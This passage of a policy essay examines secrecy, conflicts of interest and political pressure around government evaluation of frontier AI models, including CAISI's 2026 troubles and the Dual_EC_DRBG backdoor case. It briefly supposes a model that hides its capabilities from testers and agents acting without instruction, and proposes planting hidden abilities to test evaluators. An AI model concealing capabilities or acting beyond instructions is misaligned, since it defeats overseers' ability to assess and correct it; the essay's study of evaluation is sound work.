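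Developers also have trouble fixing a problem they can't see. If NNSA tells a developer that its model gave too much help on 9 of 200 secret questions, the developer doesn't know which 9. It could make the model refuse all nuclear questions, but then the model would also refuse students and reactor engineers. It can't simply train the model on the secret questions with safe answers, because the new weights might then be classified under the Energy Department's rule, which covers anything electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. A few employees could get clearances and read the transcripts, but they couldn't tell their uncleared colleagues what they had read. A list of indicators like NNSA's avoids some of this trouble, though somebody with both kinds of expertise has to write it.

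Outsiders know even less. They can't tell whether the secret questions were hard, whether the graders agreed with each other, or whether the testers gave the model enough time. The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because the people most likely to spot them may not have a security clearance.

Officials may also classify things to avoid embarrassment. The Energy Department's rule forbids anyone to use Restricted Data status to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The director can't classify new information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret. These rules are good but hard to enforce. If an evaluator missed a dangerous capability for six months and then classified the test that would have revealed it, only people with access to the test could object, and most of them would work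 for the evaluator or its sponsor.

### The unpublished testing framework

The government's framework for testing frontier models before release shows how secrecy can spread beyond the tests. President Trump's June 2026 executive order classified the process for benchmarking hacking ability, but it did not require the government to publish the wider framework or to keep it secret. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete. The next day, officials went over it with industry representatives, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

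Some of the companies the government was going to evaluate had already influenced the rules. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to be able to keep comparing different versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The request may have been reasonable, but because of the secrecy, no outside expert had the chance to argue against it.

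As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework, CBS News reported. By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is deciding, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, who can release and use powerful models. The first documents came quickly and ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

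Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the framework and the legal authority for it. On 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

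Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal letter. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which officials withheld on three grounds: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege that protects some internal communications. Another is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

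The national security ground applies only to classified information, which is odd because *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Perhaps that report was wrong or incomplete, or somebody classified the framework later.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Developers could train on published test questions, and detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to measure and improve their own systems. The names of trusted partners come from customer lists that developers gave the government in confidence, and publishing the names could show thieves which companies already have an unreleased hacking model.

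Protecting test questions from developers doesn't require classification, though. NIST keeps its face recognition photographs away from vendors without classifying them. None of these reasons obviously covers a whole seven-page framework. It presumably explains who takes part, who decides and what happens next, and a foreign hacker would gain little from knowing how a developer can appeal. Yet the letter says officials could not separate out and release any part of the records. That is hard to believe on security grounds alone. Privilege can protect even a harmless document, but officials may struggle to call the framework an internal communication after going over it with several companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

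The secrecy also makes the results less useful. A customer who hears that the government has tested a model won't know which tests were run or what counted as a pass. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, so the public can't turn to its reports instead.

On the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators asked how the government would decide which models were a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This approach is better because it puts the burden on officials to explain why each part should be secret.

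### One evaluation, four versions of the report

An evaluator can also write different versions of its own reports for different readers. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 200 secret questions about nuclear weapons, having decided beforehand that a score of 20 per cent would be cause for concern. The model scores 12 per cent, which leaves a margin of 8 percentage points. With 200 questions, the 95 per cent sampling uncertainty is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 4.5 points either way.

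The laboratory can tell the public that the model stayed below the threshold and that the margin was about 1.8 times the uncertainty. Los Alamos and Livermore make the same comparison for warheads, and it shows whether the model passed comfortably or only just. The public doesn't need the exact score, which could help someone choose the model that scores highest on knowledge of bombs. The table shows one way to divide up the rest of the information.

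| Part of the evaluation | Public | Developer | Cleared reviewers | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | What the test covers, number of questions and attempts, computing power used, level of access to the model | The public version, plus the settings used to run the model | Everything, including the grading instructions | The public version, with the full method available to cleared members and staff |
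| Threshold | Who set it, when, and the general reason | The exact figure of 20 per cent | The figure and the classified reasons for it | The figure and a classified summary of the reasons |
| Result | Below the threshold | 12 per cent, with scores for five broad subjects | Every answer and grade | 12 per cent, and what it means for national security |
| Uncertainty | Margin about 1.8 times the uncertainty, with the main weaknesses of the test | 4.5 percentage points either way | The full calculation and any disagreement between graders | The calculation's result and any dissent among the reviewers |
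| Test items | One harmless example | The same example, and a list of risk indicators if NNSA can share one | All 200 questions and answers | Normally none, but cleared committee members can ask |

The public version omits the exact threshold because a reader who had it could work out the score from the number of questions and the ratio of 1.8. The Energy Department's rule also covers harmless facts that can reveal a secret when put together, so a classification officer should check the whole public report as well as each sentence.

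The developer's version carries a similar risk. Each subject has 40 questions, so one set of scores reveals little about any single question. But if the developer could submit 20 slightly different models and compare the scores, it could tune a model to the test without seeing the questions. The laboratory should limit each release to one set of detailed scores, or use new questions for repeat tests.

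The 4.5 points also cover only chance in the laboratory's choice of questions, not the error from staff prompting the model badly, which could be much larger. The public version therefore needs to include the number of attempts and the computing power used, even though neither appears in the calculation.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the laboratory didn't change the questions or the threshold after seeing the result. Before testing, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that contains them. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if the file does. Readers couldn't recover the questions from the fingerprint, but reviewers with security clearance could later use it to confirm that the file was the original. These reviewers should come from outside the laboratory and publish an unclassified statement of whether the evidence supports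 the laboratory's conclusion.

Tiered reports take extra work, but they are much easier to write if the laboratory plans them before the test. A laboratory that combines classified and unclassified questions in one score will struggle to publish anything about that score. If it keeps the questions in separate sets, it can publish the unclassified results in full and put the rest in a classified annex.

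### Settling disputes about what is secret

Laboratories, developers and reviewers will sometimes disagree about which information is classified. For Restricted Data, the Energy Department's classification director responds first to a formal challenge, and the head of the department's environment, health, safety and security office decides the appeal. Both officials know the subject, but they work for the department that owns the weapons laboratories. It would also run the evaluations if Congress passed S. 2938.

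Disputes over the classification of other national security information, such as a hacking benchmark, can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. The panel is somewhat independent of the agency that classified the information, but every member belongs to the same administration. Judges are more independent, and in a freedom of information case they can read the disputed pages in private, but they usually defer to officials on national security. A lawsuit can also take years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times.

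A small standing panel for AI evaluations would be better. Its members should have clearances and fixed terms, and Congress should appoint some of them. The panel would need a weapons scientist, somebody who has run AI evaluations, and an experienced classification officer, none of them employed by the evaluator, its sponsor or a developer. Laboratory staff should be able to bring a dispute to the panel without asking their sponsor, because the sponsor may want the result kept secret.

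Congress could make the panel's decisions on hacking and biology tests binding unless the president overruled them in writing and informed the relevant committees. Leaving the final decision on Restricted Data with the Energy Department would be safer, because its specialists best understand what a nuclear detail could reveal. If the department rejected the panel's advice, it should have to explain why to Congress in writing.

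The panel should normally have to decide within 30 days, since some developers release a new model about every six weeks. The disputed information would stay secret until then, because nobody can take back a published weapons secret. If the panel still had significant doubt about the need for secrecy at the deadline, it should allow publication. Under its own rule, the Energy Department already leaves new nuclear information unclassified when it has that kind of doubt.

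## Conflicts of interest in contractor-run laboratories

A report can't be trusted if the laboratory gained from reaching a particular verdict, even if the report reveals as much as secrecy allows. At the nuclear weapons laboratories, the operating contractor is the most obvious party with something to gain. Livermore's contractor is Lawrence Livermore National Security. The government reimburses the company's approved costs and pays it a fee that depends on a yearly evaluation by NNSA, the laboratory's sponsor.

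### What Livermore's contractor is paid for

NNSA sets goals for the year, gives the company feedback twice, and considers the company's self-assessment at the end. A single official then decides the fee. The company can ask to meet that official and make its case, but the official can set the fee without its agreement.

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Livermore covers the year to 30 September 2025. The contractor earned 91 per cent of the available fee, the lowest score that counts as "Excellent". *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, a critical reading by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, puts the payment at roughly $46.6 million out of a possible $51.1 million.

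| Goal | Fee at stake | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $20.4 million | 93% |
| Global nuclear security | $5.1 million | 95% |
| Science and technology | $5.1 million | 98% |
| Operations, including safety and security | $7.7 million | 76% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $5.1 million | 90% |
| Leadership | $7.7 million | 95% |

Work on AI counts towards this score. NNSA praised Livermore's experts both for helping to shape a method that "transformed NNSA’s understanding of AI-related risks" and for finding ways for the wider government to adopt large language models. Both are reasonable goals for a laboratory, but an evaluator who found a serious risk would make adoption harder. NNSA also credited the company with connecting the laboratory to Amazon's cloud for work with secret nuclear weapons data, the first such link at any NNSA site. The evaluation doesn't mention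 OpenAI or Anthropic, so Livermore's contractor got no visible credit in 2025 for a partnership with either.

The 2025 goals already rewarded developing technology through "effective partnerships", and NNSA added the "exploration, expansion, and implementation of artificial intelligence applications" to that objective in the fiscal 2026 plan. The plan has no objective for the laboratory to evaluate AI models independently.

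The sums involved are small, though. The science goal is worth about $6.0 million in 2026 and has three objectives. NNSA doesn't set a separate fee for each, but if they counted equally, the one that mentions AI would be worth about $2.0 million. Scoring 80 per cent on it instead of 98 would cost the company roughly $360,000 out of a total available fee of $59.8 million, and it is hard to believe that a company would distort a nuclear assessment for that amount. The overall score also changes little from year to year. Livermore's contractor earned 92 per cent in fiscal 2024 (Robbins 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*), and *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, shows that high scores are normal among NNSA's contractors.

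Keeping the contract matters far more. In fiscal 2025, NNSA extended the Livermore contract without competition, and at recent scores each extra year is worth more than $50 million in fees. NNSA said it did this to spread out its contract competitions, a reason unrelated to AI, but a company that depends on one agency for that much money has a strong reason not to embarrass it. The evaluation also notes, under the leadership goal, that Livermore's managers removed public references to climate change after new executive orders. A contractor could reasonably conclude that its sponsor notices whether it follows the administration's line.

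AI partnerships already counted in the 2025 evaluation of Triad National Security, the contractor that runs Los Alamos. Triad earned 89 per cent of a fee worth up to about $28.5 million. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Los Alamos credits Triad with improving the laboratory's AI through "strategic partnerships with industry" and names the chipmaker Nvidia as one partner. It also praises Triad for making the Venado supercomputer and AI available across the laboratory.

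### The ties between laboratories and developers

In August 2025, Los Alamos began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, which was by then on a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia can use the machine for help with problems they can't take to an ordinary chatbot, such as how plutonium ages. In its announcement, NNSA (2025) wrote that the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, and that Los Alamos had worked with the company to assess the models' reasoning. It planned to expand the collaboration.

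This tie could bias an evaluation even without pressure from OpenAI. Suppose Los Alamos testers found that a new OpenAI model sometimes hid what it could do. Their report would raise doubts about a family of models that three weapons laboratories rely on, and their managers would have to explain why the work on Venado should continue. Knowing this in advance, the testers might ask for an extra round of checks that they would not have requested for a good result.

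The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, which OpenAI organised in February 2025, involved a much weaker tie between the laboratories and AI companies. Nearly 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories spent a day trying models from several companies. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* reported that they were expected to test Anthropic's Claude on tasks in their own fields, such as planning experiments and analysing results. The event gave the laboratories early experience with new models and gave the companies expert users and good publicity.

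One day of free access is unlikely to corrupt anyone. But skill at planning biology experiments, a selling point at an AI Jam, is a warning sign in a test for weapons risk. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who attended the event, called AI development "a race that the United States must win". Under S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI evaluation, the energy secretary would also run the program that evaluates the models.

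The Genesis Mission is the largest tie between the laboratories and AI developers. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI, and the Energy Department runs it. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Those are also the five developers that have agreed to let CAISI test their models. The Genesis agreements are loose. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a way to "explore opportunities" for further work.

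By July 2026, the mission's partners had promised more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). That is 80 times CAISSI's yearly budget, although much of it is computing credits, access to AI models and scientific expertise rather than direct funding. The department did not break down the total by company in its announcement, so outsiders can't work out how much any one developer has given. All 17 of the department's national laboratories belong to the consortium that receives this support.

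Because so many developers take part, a laboratory has less reason to favour one over another but more reason to go easy on all of them, since a harsh report on one could make the others question their support. Free credits are also a poor basis for an evaluation because the company can withdraw them.

The laboratories can offer developers scientific data in return. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that they hold decades of this data and can produce more with simulations that few others can run. Developers are short of good training data, and Congress has provided $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models with industry. CSIS worries mainly about hackers, but sharing data creates a problem for evaluation too. A laboratory whose archives helped to train a model would partly be evaluating its own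 work. It could also spoil its own tests if the data it shared included material that resembles its secret questions.

Shared hardware projects raise a milder concern. Livermore built its El Capitan supercomputer with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chipmaker AMD, and Venado runs on Nvidia's chips. The chipmakers also sell to the developers, so a laboratory that wants to get the next machine early would not want a reputation for slowing the industry down, though it has no direct reason to favor a particular model.

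Individual staff can also have conflicts of interest. Developers pay far more than government laboratories, so a scientist who tests a model may hope to work for the company that made it. A scientist who used to work for a developer may still own its shares or be close to former colleagues, or could be biased against the company after leaving on bad terms. Laboratories still gain a great deal from such people, because they know how developers train models and where problems tend to go unnoticed.

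### Laboratories that build AI

The laboratories are developing AI systems of their own. In December 2025, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for the Genesis Mission's AI work, including a shared platform for scientific discovery, in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley will lead work on a common AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators. Fermilab, the department's particle physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive in space and other extreme conditions.

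These systems don't compete with Claude or GPT today, so the conflict of interest is mostly in the future. If a laboratory builds its system on a developer's model, a bad verdict on that model also damages the laboratory's project. If the laboratory builds a competing system, a bad verdict helps its project, and the evaluation lets it see a competitor's secrets. The rule against FFRDCs competing with private companies limits the second conflict but may not remove it, because a laboratory can learn a lot from a developer's training records without selling a product. Even if the laboratory misuses nothing, a developer that suspects it of becoming a rival will share as little as it can.

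### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

The US Air Force ran into this problem in the 1950s. It wanted an intercontinental missile quickly but lacked the engineers to supervise the companies building it. In 1954 it hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to check the designs, coordinate the manufacturers and tell them what to change. The firm was good at this. Its engineers showed that the Atlas missile could have a blunter nose cone, which helped cut the missile's weight by about half.

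The manufacturers objected that Ramo-Wooldridge could see all their plans and use them to become a competitor. In February 1955 the Air Force barred it from making the hardware, but Convair, which built the Atlas, and other manufacturers still sometimes withheld documents the firm needed. Ramo-Wooldridge's main investor, Thompson Products, made missile parts and remained free to do so. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961), a House subcommittee concluded that the parent company "was clearly interested in Ramo-Wooldridge’s commercial potential".

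In 1959 the House committee recommended that the firm, by then called Space Technology Laboratories, become a non-profit if it wanted a future with the Air Force. The firm chose to remain for-profit, so the Air Force sponsored a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, in 1960. In his law journal article *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer*, Jensen also attributes the move to a non-profit to fears that the adviser would gain an unfair advantage from what it learned. Jensen was the corporation's general counsel and thought well of the arrangement, but his account of its origins cites the House committee's reports.

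*High Tech Trailblazers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an earlier case. The RAND research project began inside Douglas Aircraft, and the Air Force moved it to a separate non-profit in 1948 because of similar worries.

Ramo-Wooldridge's conflict of interest was a problem even without evidence that the firm had given bad advice. The same House committee accepted that the early missile program had succeeded, and an outside review in January 1960 found that the firm had done a good job. But a company with commercial interests can appear to be helping itself even when its decisions are honest. Once the manufacturers believed Ramo-Wooldridge was helping itself, they had a reason to withhold information from it, which made the firm less useful to the Air Force as an adviser.

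Aerospace solved the access problem with what Jensen calls enabling clauses. The Air Force's contracts required each manufacturer to attend Aerospace's meetings, answer its technical questions and accept its direction. Aerospace promised to protect the manufacturers' secrets as carefully as its own, though it would pass them to the government if required. Staff in sensitive jobs had to declare their outside interests regularly. When Aerospace's advice would change a contract, the Air Force had to issue the order formally, so Aerospace never had the final say over a company's money.

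The Energy Department could use enabling clauses too, requiring developers it contracts with to cooperate with a named evaluator, including on unreleased models. The Air Force had more leverage than the department would, because it was paying for the missiles. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses and the public could turn down the government contract. Enabling clauses would therefore help with developers that want government work, but Congress would still need to require the rest to cooperate.

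Aerospace had no stake in the manufacturers' profits, but it still depended on its sponsor, because the Air Force paid for its work.

### What each remedy would cost

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy. Each evaluation could state what the developer had given the laboratory in the past few years, including money, credits and models, and which evaluators had worked with or for the developer. Under the Air Force's 1961 policy on its non-profits, trustees were expected to declare private interests that might conflict with their duties. Laboratories would lose no expertise through disclosure and probably little access, although some developers will want to keep the terms of their deals private. But readers would still have to judge how much to discount the result, because they can't tell from a laboratory's receipt of $20 million in credits whether its testers stopped looking too early.

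Recusal, which keeps people with a conflict out of the evaluation, works well when few people have conflicts. Suppose a laboratory has 40 people who could test a frontier model, and 24 of them have worked on projects with its developer. If each test needs 12 people, the remaining 16 could run only one at a time. The laboratory would also lose the people who know that developer's models best. A sensible rule would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the developer or a recent job there, and let other experienced users of its models advise the testers but not grade results or write conclusions.

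A whole laboratory could recuse itself instead, but the Energy Department has no obvious replacement, because all its national laboratories are in the Genesis consortium and the three weapons laboratories share the Venado supercomputer.

Internal walls keep the evaluators and the partnership staff apart, with separate files, computers and managers. They protect a developer's secrets well, so they may improve the evaluators' access to its models. They do less to shield evaluators from pressure, because the two groups still share a director and the contractor's fee depends on both. Walls that are too strict can also deprive the evaluators of expertise. A physicist who uses OpenAI's models every day may notice odd behaviour that a tester would miss in a month. Partnership staff should be able to report such observations to the evaluators, but the evaluators should not share their findings or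 the developer's secrets with the partnership staff.

A ban on developer funding would stop the laboratory from taking a developer's money or credits for evaluations. It would need an exception for free access to the model being tested, which the laboratory cannot do without and the developer will usually provide. The laboratory would still have to pay for evaluations, mainly for computing, so a ban without a larger public budget could make them more independent but less accurate. The ban would also leave much of the conflict of interest in place if the developer could still give credits to the laboratory's other projects, because the director who wants those credits renewed may also approve the evaluation.

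Extending the ban to all commercial partnerships would close that gap, but the losses would be very large. Los Alamos would have to give up OpenAI's models on Venado. Livermore would lose research tools and some of the people who came to use them. Aerospace could accept a similar rule because advising the Air Force was nearly all it did, whereas the national laboratories do hundreds of other things that benefit from these partnerships. An energy secretary is unlikely to give up the Genesis Mission to make a few AI evaluations more credible, and the country would probably lose more than it gained.

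The remaining option is a separately managed evaluation unit, which could follow the strict rules without imposing them on everyone else. It would have its own director, staff and budget, and it would accept nothing from developers except access to the models under test. It could rent secure rooms and computers from a weapons laboratory. A different contractor, preferably a non-profit, should run it for a fixed fee, so that nobody's bonus depended on partnerships. Moving the unit into its own building but leaving it under Triad or Livermore's contractor would repeat the mistake of 1955, when the Air Force restricted Ramo-Wooldridge but not its parent company's interests.

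The unit would cost roughly $29–36 million a year for the 35 testers estimated earlier, and it would have to compete with the laboratories for scarce staff. Some good researchers would rather build things than test them. But it could well have better access than a laboratory with commercial projects, since a developer would have less reason to fear that its secrets would help a rival. The unit should also answer to an office that doesn't run the Genesis Mission, because otherwise its sponsor would still want favorable findings about the models.

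Disclosure, recusal and a one-way wall are worth adopting now, because the laboratories are already testing models and a separate unit would take years to set up. These measures are probably enough for routine work, such as helping a developer improve a filter, but a verdict that the public or Congress will rely on needs the separate unit.

### Whether evaluators need partnerships to stay competent

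The best argument against strict separation is that evaluators would not understand what they are testing. Models change every few weeks, and much of the skill in testing them comes from constant use. Anthropic's nuclear classifier also came out of close cooperation with NNSA, which strict separation would have prevented.

This argument justifies contact with a company but not taking its money. A tester can use a model every day as a paying customer. The work with NNSA required an exchange of prompts and results, which a laboratory could do without taking the company's credits. Most of the experience that scientists gain from partnerships also isn't in testing. Someone who uses a model to analyse plutonium data learns whether it is good at that task, but may learn very little about whether it would deceive its operators.

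The Air Force faced the same objection and let its non-profits spend part of their fees on independent research, within limits, to maintain a healthy scientific climate. An AI evaluation unit would need something similar, perhaps a fifth of each person's time for research they choose themselves. It could also borrow staff from a laboratory's partnership side for a year or two, provided they did not work on their former partners' models.

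An outside team could also test the evaluators' competence directly by training a hidden ability or unwanted behavior into a model and seeing whether they find it. If people from the partnership projects did much better at this than the separate unit, the laboratories would have good evidence that commercial ties are worth some loss of independence. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that evaluators need such ties rests largely on assertions by laboratories and companies that benefit from them.

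## Protecting findings from political and industry pressure

An evaluation unit that took nothing from developers would still depend on the government that created it. Officials could pick its director, set its budget and decide which of its reports were published, and so bias what the public learns without changing any results. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models and finds serious problems in 10. If its superiors release all 30 favourable reports but only two of the others, readers see problems in 2 of 32 models, or about 6 per cent, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

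Dismissals influence findings more slowly. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two officials in charge of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US government. The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report* notes that this came weeks after the council had undercut President Trump's legal case for deporting alleged gang members without due process. Gabbard has described such changes as a fight against politicisation. Whatever the motive, the dismissals may make other officials more reluctant to write unwelcome assessments.

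A developer can put pressure on an evaluator by withholding its next model. Suppose the developer releases nine models a year, and a blunt report carries a one-in-five chance of losing access to all of them. By being blunt, the evaluator would then lose an average of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, evaluations. Even a director who cares a great deal about safety might soften a paragraph to avoid that loss, and do the same for the next model. This gradual shift towards the interests of those an evaluator assesses or answers to is called capture, and each step can look reasonable to the people taking it.

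The public accounts of CAISI's troubles in 2026 describe pressure from the administration, not from developers. One developer, OpenAI, asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center, then called CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department's on-the-record statement covers only Fall.

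The rest comes from unnamed people whose accounts don't quite match. Mitchell's sources in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said the plan changed during Burns's onboarding, before the job had properly begun. Other accounts say Burns was four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. This motive is plausible but unproven. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

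If the Post is right, the dismissal also affects recruitment. Former employees of developers are some of the best testers available, and they now have to wonder whether they could lose a government job because of a past employer's quarrel with the president.

In May the department's web page on its new testing agreements disappeared. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that numerous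 agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The first objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd. On 30 June he asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", in a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rather than to the commerce secretary, whose department runs the center.

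Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Commerce confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. An unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent director in November.

Three days after the resignation, the center published a model evaluation, so the June order either wasn't a complete ban or wasn't enforced as one. The report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a Chinese model made by Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached 28.5 with their safeguards switched off, so the report also informed the public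 that American models were much better at hacking.

The center publishes very little about American models, the ones in which its government and industry have the most at stake. NIST's list of AI news in early December 2026 includes two evaluations of particular models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and in late 2024, under its original name, it published joint reports with UK AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The June order can't fully explain the focus on Chinese models, because the DeepSeek evaluation dates from April.

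Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In a letter to Commerce on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The administration's own AI plan had asked for that work. Khanna also asked Commerce to explain the two directors' departures, the deleted page and the blocked reports by 1 September. He writes that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns, although Commerce described Fall's departure as a resignation.

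By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general AI web page to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. By October, the center was signing documents under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This was its third name in three years. The changes don't alter its test results, but each one makes it a little harder for outsiders to connect the institution with its record.

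On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If so, they had been helping to run it since around April, before the order to stop publishing, and Budd had written to the right officials.

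The Associated Press also reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. An informal reporting line is in some ways worse than a formal one, because no document limits what the White House may ask for, and staff who refuse a request can't point to a rule.

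The center still publishes guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The tenth is to share information publicly. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people with a task, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). This work is useful and lets outsiders criticise the center's methods, but it doesn't include what the center found when it used those methods on an American model.

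### The case for being close to the White House

Some people welcome the new arrangement because they think it could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The argument about prominence is a good one, since even a fully independent evaluator is of little use if decision-makers don't read its reports. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article written before Fall resigned, describes how little the center mattered when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests appear to have had little effect on it.

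Britain's experience supports the same argument. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington, although neither can give a developer orders. UK AISI also seems to do more of the visible work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

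The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides what the center gets. A draft bill would have authorised $100 million. Lawmakers tried to get closer to that figure in the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. A president who wanted a larger budget could help, but could do so just as easily with the center's staff still in the Commerce Department.

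CAISI could also inform the White House without letting it run the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the president's economic advisers the monthly jobs figures shortly before it publishes them. The advisers can prepare a response but can't change the numbers or stop their release. CAISI could brief Kratsios and Cairncross on a finished evaluation in the same way. That would give the center most of the influence its supporters hope for, and the officials would lose only the power to edit or suppress a report.

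### How the NSA's random number generator became a NIST standard

The NSA co-wrote the October guidance, and the June executive order gives the agency's director a large role in measuring models' hacking ability. NIST has reason to be careful about working with the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which many cryptographers now believe contained a back door.

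Encryption depends on random numbers because computers use them to make secret keys. An attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is. Computers usually rely on a generator, which stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers. In each round, the generator uses a secret number to produce an output and a new secret number. Someone who sees the output should not be able to find the secret.

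Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers using two fixed, public points on a curve, P and Q. It multiplies Q by its current secret, s, and outputs most of the result as its random number. It also multiplies P by s to get the next secret. Multiplying is easy on this kind of curve, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sQ to s.

The trouble comes if whoever chose the points picked a number d, set P = dQ, and kept d. That person can take the output and multiply it by d:

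d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Multiplying the output by d gives the generator's next secret, which is enough to predict all its later output. In ordinary arithmetic, let Q be 5 and d be 7, so that P is 35. If s is 4, the output is 20. Multiplying 20 by 7 gives 140, which is also 4 × 35. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find s by dividing 20 by 5, but on the curve only the person who holds d has a shortcut. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker has to try 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

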